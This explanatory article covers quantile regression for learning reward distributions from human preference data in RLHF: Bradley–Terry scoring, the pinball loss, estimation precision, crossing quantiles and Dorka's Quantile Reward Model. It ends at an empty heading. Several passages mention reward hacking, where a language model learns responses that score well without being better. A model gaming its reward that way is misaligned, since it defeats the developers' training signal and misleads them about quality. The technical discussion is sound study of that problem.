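# Quantile regression for learning reward distributions from preference data

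## What is a reward distribution, and what can its spread mean?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how good people would judge a response to a given prompt to be. Developers use reward models to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The usual reward model gives each response a single number. A reward distribution replaces that number with a spread of possible values. One way to learn the distribution is quantile regression, a statistical method that estimates chosen percentiles, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th. Dorka (2024) applied it to language models' responses in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, under the name Quantile Reward Model (QRM).

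How useful such a spread is depends on what causes it. A wide spread may come from judges who disagree, careless labels or too little training data, and a developer would want to respond differently to each.

### From human judgments to a trained model

Reward models are used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure in three steps. Developers first take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples until it can follow a user's request. They then collect human judgments of responses and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

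The judgments usually come in pairs: a person sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. To turn these marks into scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It ties the chance that people prefer response A to response B to the scores r(A) and r(B):

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

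Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities, and the scores have no natural zero. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the choice people made. The loss is 0.13 if the model gave that choice a probability of 88%, and 2.13 if it gave 12%.

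The reinforcement-learning step trains the language model to maximise the score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this step. Because a reward model only approximates human judgment, strong optimisation produces responses that score well without being any better. The penalty is meant to limit this problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

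RLHF is no longer the only method used in this late stage of training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) explains that the reward can also come from a program that verifies the answer or from a language model that grades it against a rubric. Reward models fitted to preferences remain attractive for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the response. People can also reasonably disagree about responses to these tasks.

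### What one number leaves out

Suppose a user asks what Schrödinger's cat is, and a hundred judges rate a dense, technical answer from 0 to 4. Forty give it 0, ten give it 1, ten give it 3 and forty give it 4, so the average is 2. All hundred judges rate a second, bland answer 2. A reward model that predicts the average rating gives both answers the same score. So does a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the judges' comparisons, because fifty judges prefer the technical answer and fifty prefer the bland one. Training a language model on either kind of score therefore doesn't favour one answer over the other, even though forty judges gave the technical answer the lowest possible rating.

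Reward models often score one response clearly above another even when people are split over which is better, though a tie would at least reflect the split. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained standard reward models on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. The models scored the two responses about as far apart when the judges disagreed as when they agreed. This held even when the training data included every judge's label and not just the majority's.

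A single score can also favour the wrong response when some users have much more at stake than others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and lose 1 unit of value from the information, while the other 20% gain 10. Including it adds 1.2 units of value on average. But a response that includes it loses four comparisons in five, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it 1.39 below a response that doesn't. The comparisons record how often each response wins, but not how much users gain or lose.

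### Terms for judgments and for spread

A *rating* is an absolute score for one response, such as a judge giving the technical answer a 3 out of 4. A *pairwise preference* is a label for which of two responses to the same prompt a judge found better, such as the technical answer over the bland one. Two unequal ratings imply a preference, but the preference is not enough to recover the ratings. Theories of choice explain preferences with a *latent utility*, an unobserved value that the judge attaches to each response and compares when choosing. If a judge's latent utilities are 3.2 for the technical answer and 2.9 for the bland one, the judge picks the technical answer, and the dataset records only that choice.

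A *quantile* is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies, and a percentile is a quantile with the share expressed in hundredths. When ratings are whole numbers, many judges may give exactly the boundary rating, so the quantile is taken to be the lowest rating such that at least the given share of judges gave that rating or a lower one. For the technical answer, the 0.25 quantile is 0 and the 0.75 quantile is 4. The *quantile function*, Q(τ), gives the quantile for every share τ between 0 and 1. For the same answer, Q(0.45) = 1. A *peak*, or mode, is a value around which a distribution concentrates. The technical answer's distribution is multimodal, with peaks at 0 and 4, while the bland answer's has a single peak at 2.

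*Hidden context* is anything that affects a judgment but does not reach the reward model, such as whether the judge has studied physics. Siththaranjan and colleagues use it to define a reward distribution precisely. They write the latent utility as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context. The reward distribution of a is the distribution of u(a, z) when a is fixed and z is drawn at random from all the circumstances in which people give judgments. An ordinary preference dataset shows only how often u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z) for some other response b.

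### Where the spread comes from

Much of the spread is lasting disagreement between judges. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in contested pairs into ten categories, including vague prompts, length, formatting and refusals. They traced most of it to individual taste rather than mistakes. For example, two responses to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and a judge who prefers short answers will probably keep preferring them.

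Judges may also apply different criteria, sometimes because they were given different instructions. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset mixes comparisons in which people chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the less harmful one. The same person can prefer clear directions for something dangerous under the first instruction and reject them under the second. A reward model trained on the merged data gets no information about which instruction applied.

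Spread can also come from label noise, the variation caused by misreading, haste or misclicks. Siththaranjan and colleagues count this as hidden context too. In the simplest model, each response has an underlying value μ(a), and the judge compares these values after adding an independent random error to each. This noise is hard to tell from disagreement. If each judge labels a response only once, consistent people with different tastes can produce the same ratings as like-minded people who err at random.

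Limited data is a separate matter, because it affects the estimate and not the judgments. Statisticians speak of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness in the data themselves. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, gives the standard way to split a variance between them:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \theta]\big] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X, \theta]\big]$$

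Here X is the input, Y the label and θ the model's unknown parameters. The first term on the right is epistemic and measures how much the average prediction varies across parameter values consistent with the data. The second is aleatoric, the variance that would remain if we knew the true parameters.

The technical answer's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.84, regardless of how many judges are sampled. The standard error of the average rating shrinks as judges are added, from 0.92 with four randomly chosen judges to 0.18 with a hundred and 0.02 with ten thousand.

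More labels of the same kind remove only the uncertainty that comes from limited data, so they make the estimate of the reward distribution more precise without narrowing the distribution itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that even infinite data need not shrink the result to a single value in distributional preference learning (DPL), their family of methods for fitting a distribution per response directly to pairwise preferences. Other kinds of data could reduce the spread. If the dataset recorded the criterion and the reward model received it as an input, the spread due to mixed criteria would separate into one distribution per criterion. Repeated labels from the same judge would let random mistakes average out. Disagreement between people would remain in both cases, though a model given the judge's identity could predict each person's view.

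Inferring a spread from pairwise data also requires an assumption about where the randomness enters. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one fixed reward and treats only the choice as random, so under that model, as *RewardUQ* points out, a learned reward can be uncertain only because data is limited. Some researchers instead let the reward itself vary from one judgment to the next, which moves the predicted choices towards 50–50. A 60–40 split can therefore mean a small gap between two fixed rewards or a larger gap between two rewards that vary.

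### Three distributions that share a vocabulary

Papers on reward models use "distribution" and "quantile" for three different things. In QRM and DPL, the terms describe the spread across judgments of one response. In other work, they describe a predictor's possible errors or the range of responses a language model might write.

| | Judgments of one response | Errors of the predictor | Responses from a language model |
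|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The judge, the criterion, slips | The parameter values that fit the data | The response |
| Meaning of a low 0.05 quantile | About one judgment in twenty is this bad | The true reward could plausibly be this low | About one response in twenty scores this low |
| Effect of more human labels | A sharper estimate of the same spread | A narrower spread | None until someone retrains a model |

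Distributions over a predictor's errors usually come from ensembles or Bayesian methods. An ensemble is a set of reward models, or of output layers on one model, trained from different starting points. Where their scores diverge, the data do not determine the reward. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the parameters and derives the uncertainty from it. Both methods give an interval around the predicted reward. This interval can be wide for an unusual response that every human would rate 4, and narrow and centred on 2 for the technical answer that judges disagree about.

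Some authors keep these two distributions separate. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, classifies reward models that predict ambiguity in human data separately from Bayesian ones. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) instead treats ensembles, Bayesian models and QRM as sources of one distribution p(r | x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response. From this distribution it derives a cautious score, −β log E[e^(−r/β)], which equals μ − σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and it links β to the weight on the KL penalty.

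The algebra works for any distribution, but the meaning of the score depends on which distribution is used. With an ensemble, the score penalizes responses that the reward model may have misjudged, while with QRM it penalizes responses that people disagree about. Hahami and colleagues say that the variance term is useful only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty, whereas Dorka built QRM to capture aleatoric uncertainty. Penalizing disputed responses may still be sensible, but it needs a justification other than protection against reward hacking.

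Even if every response has a single, undisputed score, the scores of the responses a language model might write to a prompt form a distribution with quantiles. Two papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 use such quantiles. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces a response's reward with its percentile rank, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. For continuous rewards, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a normalising constant that is otherwise intractable takes the exact value β(e^(1/β) − 1), and the language model can learn from single scored responses instead of pairs. On LeetCode programming problems, the method raised the average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs. The developers of the open language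 model Apertus also adopted the method, sampling ten reference responses per prompt to compute the ranks (*Apertus*, 2025).

*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du et al., 2025) introduces Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets users specify the improvement they want at any quantile of the model's outputs and enforces it with an augmented reward. In tests on conversation and code generation, quality rose in the targeted tails while overall performance held steady. If the reward is an ordinary single number, raising the 0.05 quantile across outputs makes low-scoring outputs rarer, but it does not guard against a response that a minority of judges detest if its average score is good.

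## How does quantile regression estimate percentiles, and how precisely?

Suppose ten judges rate one response on a scale from 0 to 10 and give it 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9. The mean is 5.1, a rating nobody gave. Sorting the ratings and counting gives a 0.25 quantile of 2 and a 0.75 quantile of 9. A reward model can't rely on this method, because it has to predict quantiles for responses that nobody has rated, and its training data may contain only one rating for each response. Quantile regression instead trains the model with the pinball loss, a loss function whose minimum lies at the chosen quantile.

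### The pinball loss

For a rating y, an estimate q and a level τ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y-q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\[2pt] (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

A rating above the estimate adds τ to the loss per point of distance, and a rating below it adds 1 − τ. At τ = 0.25, a rating below the estimate therefore adds three times as much per point as one above it, which lowers the best estimate. At q = 2, the two 1s in the example contribute 1.5, the two 8s contribute 3 and the three 9s contribute 5.25, for a total loss of 9.75. The total is 10.25 at q = 1 and 24.75 at q = 8.

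To see why the minimum is a quantile, let F(q) be the share of ratings at or below q, and raise q by a tiny amount. The loss grows at rate 1 − τ for the share F(q) below the estimate and shrinks at rate τ for the share 1 − F(q) above it. The slope of the expected loss is the difference:

$$(1-\tau)\,F(q)-\tau\,\bigl(1-F(q)\bigr)=F(q)-\tau$$

As q increases, the loss falls while F(q), the share of ratings below q, is less than τ, and rises once F(q) exceeds τ. The minimum is therefore at the τ-quantile, where F(q) reaches τ. In the example, F is 0.2 between 1 and 2, so at τ = 0.25 the slope is −0.05 per rating, or −0.5 for all ten, and the loss drops from 10.25 to 9.75. Between 2 and 8, F is 0.5 and the slope for all ten is 2.5, so the loss rises by 15 over the six points.

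For the median, τ is 0.5 and the slope between 2 and 8 is zero. The total loss is 17.5 at every value from 2 to 8, so all of them minimise it. Reporting the lowest as the quantile is a convention that is not part of the loss and does not affect training.

The slope depends only on which side of the estimate each rating falls, not on how far away it is. If someone mistyped one of the 9s as 90, the mean would jump from 5.1 to 13.2, but the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles would stay at 2 and 9. The loss needs a number y to compare with the estimate, such as a rating, and a pairwise preference doesn't provide one.

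*Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) traces the lopsided linear loss back at least to Francis Edgeworth in 1888. Fitting a line by minimising absolute errors is older, going back to Boscovich in the 18th century. This work was limited to the median until *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended it to every quantile and worked out the large-sample distribution of the estimates.

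### From a list of ratings to a reward model

In a regression, the quantile varies with the inputs. The simplest version predicts it as a weighted sum of input features and chooses the weights that minimize total pinball loss over the dataset. The fit then lies above roughly a share τ of the data points. Koenker shows that if N of the n points lie strictly below the fit and the model has p weights, then τ lies between N/n and (N + p)/n, unless unusually many points fall exactly on the fit. With ten weights and 10,000 ratings, the share of ratings below the fit is within a tenth of a percentage point of τ.

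The bound covers only the training data as a whole. A model can have 25% of all ratings below its predicted 0.25 quantile even if it places that quantile too high for every poem and too low for every proof.

A reward model uses the same loss with richer inputs. Dorka feeds the prompt and response into a frozen language model and trains a separate linear layer on the resulting feature vector for each quantile of each attribute, such as helpfulness. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train one network with an output for each quantile level and add up the pinball losses.

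In either design a single rating updates every quantile. Write α for the learning rate and q_i for the output at level τ_i. Ignoring the features, the step is

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \alpha\,\bigl(\tau_i-\mathbf{1}[\,y<q_i\,]\bigr)$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the rating lies below the output and 0 otherwise. Start the outputs for 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all at 5. A rating of 8 raises them by 0.25α, 0.5α and 0.75α. A rating of 2 then lowers them by 0.75α, 0.5α and 0.25α. After the two ratings the lowest output has moved down by 0.5α, the highest has moved up by 0.5α and the middle one is back at 5. The outputs fan out in this way until each has about its own share of ratings below it.

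This update comes from Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), who brought the method to reinforcement learning in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. Their agent played video games and learned the distribution of its return, the total discounted reward it goes on to collect. An earlier algorithm, C51, used fixed, evenly spaced values over a preset range and learned a probability for each. Dabney and colleagues instead fixed the probabilities and learned the values. With 200 quantiles per action, their agent reached a median best score of 211% of the human baseline over 57 Atari games, against 178% for C51.

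They also had a theoretical reason. A natural measure of the distance between two distributions is the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the area between their cumulative curves. But minimising that distance to small samples in general leads to the wrong distribution, even when the samples come from the right one. The pinball loss doesn't have this problem, because its gradient on a single random sample equals the true gradient on average. For reward models, this property matters most, since it lets a developer learn a spread from data with one rating per response.

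It also determines what kind of spread the model learns. With one rating per response, the model can learn a distribution only by pooling responses with similar features. Suppose the features don't separate correct proofs from subtly wrong ones, and every judge gives the correct ones a 9 and the wrong ones a 2. The model will then predict peaks at 2 and 9 for every proof, even though the judges agree on each one. Features that separated the two kinds of proof would remove that part of the spread.

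The pinball loss has a sharp corner at zero, so the size of its gradient doesn't shrink as an estimate nears a rating. Dabney and colleagues also tried the quantile Huber loss, which rounds off the corner within a distance κ. It scored better than the plain version in their experiments (211% against 199%), but its minimum is no longer exactly at the quantile. For the ten ratings with κ = 1, the 0.25 estimate is 1.89 instead of 2. This difference hardly matters to an agent choosing between moves in a game, but it matters more if someone intends to read the output as a percentile of human opinion.

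### Reading peaks and gaps from the quantiles

A list of quantiles also describes a distribution's shape. Between two neighbouring levels lies a known share of the judgments, the step in τ, spread over a known width, the step in Q. Dividing one by the other gives the average density there, which measures how thickly the judgments cluster:

$$f \approx \frac{\Delta\tau}{\Delta Q}$$

In the limit of small steps between levels, the density is exactly 1 divided by the slope of the quantile function. The density has a peak where the quantiles barely rise from one level to the next, because judgments are crowded together there, and a gap where the quantiles jump.

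The quantiles of the ten ratings at levels 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95 are 1 at the first four levels, 2 at the next six, 8 at the next four and 9 at the last five. The jump from 2 to 8 between levels 0.50 and 0.55 is the gap between the two groups of judges.

The signs are subtler when the distribution is smooth. For example, half the judgments of a response might come from a normal distribution centred at −2 and half from one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The table gives some of the steps in the upper half, and the lower half mirrors it.

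| Levels | Quantiles | Implied density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.00 to 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.74 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 1.48 to 1.75 | 0.18 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 1.75 to 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 2.00 to 2.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 2.84 to 3.28 | 0.11 |

The true density is 0.20 at the peak and 0.054 at the midpoint. The quantiles recover the peak well but make the valley look slightly shallower than it is, because the first step averages over the valley floor and part of the slope.

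These quantiles are exact. Sampling error makes the steps between estimated quantiles uneven, and a chance run of short steps can look like a peak. With n ratings, a step of 0.05 in τ contains about n/20 of them, so the implied density has a relative error of roughly 1/√(n/20), which is 14% for 1,000 ratings and 45% for 100. The valley in the table would be clear with 1,000 ratings but doubtful with 100.

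Pan and colleagues use the same reading. Their K + 1 outputs divide the reward scale into K intervals that each hold about 1/K of the distribution, and they merge neighbouring intervals into the shortest range that covers a target share of held-out ratings. To guarantee this coverage for individual responses, and not just on average, they assume that the distribution has one peak. A single range is also a poor summary of a distribution with two peaks. The shortest range that holds 80% of the ten ratings runs from 2 to 9, even though no ratings fall between 2 and 8.

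Their outermost outputs, at levels 0 and 1, also have no unique best value. At τ = 0 the slope F(q) − τ is zero for every q below the lowest rating, so the loss is the same for all of those values. At τ = 1 the same is true for every q above the highest rating.

Many grids leave out the most extreme levels for this reason. QRM, for instance, uses 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95. Such a grid doesn't show how extreme the lowest and highest 5% of judgments are. If 96 of 100 judges give a response an 8 and the other four give it a 0, all 19 quantiles equal 8, just as they would if the four had given it a 7. Detecting that a small minority finds a response appalling would require adding levels such as 0.01, where quantiles are harder to estimate.

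Inside the grid, too, the quantiles determine only the total share of judges between neighbouring levels. If 4% of judges clustered at 5, in the middle of the gap, all 19 values could stay the same.

The 19 values also don't average to the mean. For the ten ratings, they average 4.9, not 5.1, because the levels leave out part of the top group. Dabney and colleagues place their levels at the midpoints of equal slices. They prove that this gives the closest fit in Wasserstein distance for a given number of equally weighted values. Twenty midpoint levels (0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975) average to exactly 5.1 for these ratings.

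### How precise the estimates are

With n independent ratings from one distribution, and n large, the variance of an estimated quantile is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\hat Q(\tau)\bigr)\approx\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n\,f^2}$$

where f is the density at the true quantile. The formula has a simple origin. The number of ratings that land below the true quantile varies like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that comes up heads with probability τ, so the share below it is off by about √(τ(1−τ)/n). Dividing by f turns that error in the share into an error in the reward. Where ratings are dense, a small shift in q is enough to correct the share. Where they are sparse, q has to move a long way.

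With 1,000 ratings, the standard errors are as follows.

| Distribution | Level τ | Density there | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.50 | 0.399 | 0.04 |
| Standard normal | 0.05 | 0.103 | 0.07 |
| Standard normal | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.12 |
| Two normal peaks at ±2 | 0.25 | 0.199 | 0.07 |
| Two normal peaks at ±2 | 0.50 | 0.054 | 0.29 |

In the tails of a normal distribution, τ(1 − τ) gets smaller, but the density falls faster, so the estimates become less precise. Only about ten of the 1,000 ratings lie below the 0.01 quantile, and the estimate depends on those and the ratings closest to them. A developer who wants to penalise the worst reactions to a response therefore relies on the least certain outputs.

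In the last row, where the ratings form two separated peaks, the median has a standard error of 0.29, while the mean of the same 1,000 ratings has a standard error of 0.07. Reducing the median's standard error to 0.04, its value for a single normal peak, would take about 55 times as many ratings. This is the more surprising result because people usually think of the median as the safe, robust choice, and Bassett and Koenker recommended estimators built from regression quantiles partly because they do much better than least squares for many non-normal errors.

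It isn't obvious what n should be for a reward model. The dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of ratings, but only ratings of similar responses are informative about a given response, and several ratings from one judge carry less information than the same number from different judges. The formula also covers only sampling error, not errors in the labels. The standard errors above are best read as a guide to how much harder some quantiles are to estimate than others.

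### Why the median can leap between peaks

The variance formula breaks down if the density at the quantile is zero. Suppose half of all judges give a response 1 or 2, the other half give it 8 or 9, and we sample 1,001 of them at random. If at least 501 of the sampled judges gave low scores, the sample median is 2. Otherwise it is 8. Each outcome has a probability of one half, even if we sample 100,001 judges instead.

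Jentsch and Leucht proved this for the simplest case, data that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. As the sample grows, the distribution of the sample median approaches a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. The bootstrap, a standard way to estimate error by redrawing samples from the data, also fails in this case, so a developer who relied on it could get a misleading error bar. The same problem can occur when ratings aren't whole numbers. *Fundamentals of non-parametric statistical inference for integrated quantiles* (2025) uses a continuous distribution from 0 to 2 with no values between 0.5 and 1.5. The sample median doesn't settle on one value there either, and its distribution shows no sign of the usual normal curve in simulations with 100,000 observations per sample.

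A near tie behaves much like an exact tie until the sample is large. If the low camp has 52% of judges, the true median is 2, but the median of a sample of 101 judges still falls in the high camp about a third of the time. This happens about 10% of the time with 1,001 judges and less than one time in 10,000 with 10,001 judges.

The density can also touch zero only at the median, a case between an empty gap and an ordinary valley. *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC* (2024), a paper on confidence intervals, covers this case with an exponent ρ. The share of judgments within a small distance h of the median shrinks in proportion to h to the power ρ, and the width of an ideal interval shrinks in proportion to n to the power −1/(2ρ). In the ordinary case ρ is 1, and ten times as much data cuts the error by about two-thirds. If the density dips to zero like a parabola, ρ is 3, and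 the same increase in data cuts the error by only about a third.

Feldman and Tucker (1966), in *Estimation of Non-Unique Quantiles*, constructed estimates that converge to the smallest valid quantile for any distribution. For the median, one way to do this is to estimate the quantile at a level slightly below 0.5 and let that level approach 0.5 more slowly than the sampling error shrinks. They also studied the median of averages of pairs, which converges to the centre of the gap if the distribution is symmetric but may not converge otherwise. Neither is a natural summary of divided opinion, because the first always gives a value from the low group and the second gives a value that nobody holds.

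A neural network trained with the pinball loss doesn't follow any such rule. For the evenly split response, ratings from the two camps push the median output up and down by equal amounts wherever it is between 2 and 8. Its final value therefore depends on the order of the training data, its starting value and what the network learns about similar responses. It may well end up near 5, where it looks just like a mean. Pan and colleagues use the median as the single score for reinforcement learning, which is riskiest for responses that split people evenly.

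The neighbouring quantiles vary much less between samples than the median does. In samples of 1,001 from the evenly divided population, the 0.45 quantile is 2 and the 0.55 quantile is 8, each more than 99.9% of the time. The gap between 2 and 8 is easy to estimate even though the median inside it is not, so it is a good idea to check several quantiles before trusting any one of them.

### When quantiles cross

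A true quantile function never falls as τ rises, since a value with 60% of judgments below it can't be lower than one with 50% below it. Estimated quantiles can break this rule because each level has its own parameters. In a linear model, two quantile lines cross somewhere unless their slopes are equal. If the 0.25 quantile is 2 + 0.5x and the 0.75 quantile is 6 − 0.5x for some feature x, the lines meet at x = 4, and beyond that point the estimated lower quartile is above the upper one. Nothing in QRM's separate linear layers prevents this.

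*Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) distinguishes two causes of crossing. One is estimation error, where the true curves are in order but the estimated ones cross because there is too little data. The other is a model with the wrong form, whose best fit would cross even with unlimited data, as with the two lines above.

They fix this by computing the estimated quantiles at a fine, even grid of levels, sorting the values in increasing order and assigning them back to the levels. Suppose the true quantiles at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 2, 4 and 7, and the model outputs 3, 2.5 and 7. The errors are 1, 1.5 and 0. Sorting gives 2.5, 3 and 7, which reduces the errors to 0.5, 1 and 0.

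Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the sorted curve is never further from the true one than the original was, whether measured by average, squared or largest error. This holds at any sample size and for any estimator, even a bad one. If the underlying fit is in order and only noise caused the crossing, sorting also leaves the large-sample standard errors unchanged.

Sorting therefore improves accuracy with little effort, but it can hide evidence that the model is misspecified. The authors consider crossing that persists as data accumulate a fairly clear sign of misspecification, and they advise choosing a more flexible model. They also propose a test that builds a confidence band around the unsorted curves and rejects the model if the sorted curve leaves the band anywhere. A developer who sorts by default and never looks at the raw outputs will miss this evidence.

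Sorted quantiles can also suggest false peaks. In the example, the sorted quantiles at 0.25 and 0.5 are 0.5 apart, which implies an average density of 0.5 between them, but the true gap is 2 and the true average density is 0.125. Outputs that crossed tend to be close together after sorting, and closely spaced quantiles look like a peak. A peak that appears only where the raw outputs were out of order is therefore weak evidence of a real one.

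Another approach is to prevent crossing during the fit. In 2005, Roger Koenker and Pin Ng did this by constraining the estimated percentiles to stay in order, though Chernozhukov and colleagues noted that nobody had yet studied the statistical properties of the resulting estimates.

### Quantiles, bell curves and bins

The simplest alternative is for the reward model to output the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, also called a Gaussian. For the ten ratings, these are 5.1 and 3.5. The resulting curve is highest near 5 and puts 43% of judgments between 3 and 7, though none of the ratings fall there. More data wouldn't fix this, because a normal distribution always has one peak.

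A model with fixed bins outputs a probability for each of several preset values, as C51 does for game returns, so it can represent any number of peaks. Fixed bins work very well for whole-number ratings. Nine bins from 1 to 9 reproduce the ten ratings exactly, and they would also capture a minority of 4% that a grid of 19 quantiles misses. But someone has to choose the range and width of the bins in advance. Quantile outputs move to wherever the data are, so they suit continuous scores, or scores whose range differs widely between prompts.

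Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object that Gaussian outputs can have only one peak, that binned outputs are only as fine as the bin spacing, and that QRM's fixed grid suffers from crossing quantiles and unstable tails. Their model instead draws repeated samples from a learned distribution using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators.

Quantile crossing is a less serious problem than unstable tail estimates, because sorting the estimates easily fixes it, at least when noise causes the crossing. Tail estimates are unstable mostly because few judgments fall there, and changing the output format doesn't add any. A Gaussian's 0.01 quantile looks steadier because the model extrapolates it from the middle of the distribution, which helps only if the tail is actually Gaussian.

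## How does the Quantile Reward Model combine ratings and preferences?

Dorka's QRM learns the percentiles from ratings because the pinball loss requires numerical labels. It uses preferences to train a smaller network that weights each rated attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty, for a given prompt. Preferences affect the final reward distribution only through these weights, so they provide no direct information about its shape.

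Dorka took the two-stage design from ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted to train on ratings because converting ratings into preferences loses information. For example, a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. ArmoRM predicts one number for each attribute by minimising squared error, whereas QRM predicts 19 percentiles for each.

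### From ratings to percentiles

The prompt and response first pass through a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, which an earlier team had already trained as an ordinary reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. The model's internal state at the end of the response, a list of 4,096 numbers, serves as the features. Dorka keeps the model's parameters frozen and could therefore compute the features once for the whole dataset and reuse them.

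The model fits 361 separate linear regressions to the features, one for each of 19 percentiles (the 5th, 10th and so on up to the 95th) of each of 19 attributes. Each regression minimises the pinball loss plus a penalty of 0.003 times the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The penalty has a stronger effect at the outer percentiles because the pinball gradient is smaller there. Its typical size at quantile level τ is √(τ(1−τ)), which is 0.5 at the median but only 0.22 at the 5th percentile, so a feature needs a stronger link with the ratings to get a nonzero weight. The regressions for the outer percentiles will therefore tend to use fewer features and give predictions that differ less between responses.

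The ratings come from eight datasets, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Seven of them define the attributes:

| Dataset | Examples | Attributes | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | People |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe | People |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 |
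| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability of code | Language model |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Score | Language model |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality | Language model |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Judge's score | Language model |

The eighth dataset contains 2,400 mathematics examples and adds to UltraFeedback's instruction-following ratings. To save computation, Dorka used at most 60,000 examples per attribute, a limit that affects only UltraFeedback and Prometheus. That leaves roughly 840,000 ratings, about a quarter of them from people.

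People rated only six of the 19 attributes. For the other 13, the percentiles describe how a language model's ratings vary across responses with similar features, not how much people disagree. Even for the human-rated attributes, the spread comes largely from pooling similar responses. Dorka lists training on several conflicting labels for the same response as future work.

Some attributes overlap, such as the helpfulness ratings in both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues kept these separate because about 200 Americans rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, using different rubrics. QRM also keeps them separate, so it can predict that people would find a response unhelpful but GPT-4 would find it helpful. Whether the final distribution shows that conflict depends on how QRM combines the attributes.

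### Correcting for length

Most of the attributes are correlated with verbosity, so a model that simply added them up would favour long responses. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each attribute's score:

$$r_m' = r_m - \lambda_m\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Wang and colleagues chose each λ so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. If λ is 0.6 for helpfulness, a long response with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity gets a corrected score of 0.26. A short response with 0.7 and 0.4 gets 0.46, so it now ranks higher.

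Dorka reuses the same penalties and writes only that QRM adjusts the quantile estimates accordingly, which could mean either of two methods. Subtracting one number, such as 0.6 times the mean verbosity, shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape. Subtracting 0.6 times the matching verbosity percentile from each helpfulness percentile changes the shape and can put the results in the wrong order. For example, if the quartiles are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 for verbosity, the corrected values are 0.32, 0.30 and 0.22, but quartiles should never decrease. The two methods give nearly the same mean, so the choice makes little difference to the model's score, but it may matter a great deal to anyone who reads the percentiles.

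### What the preferences train

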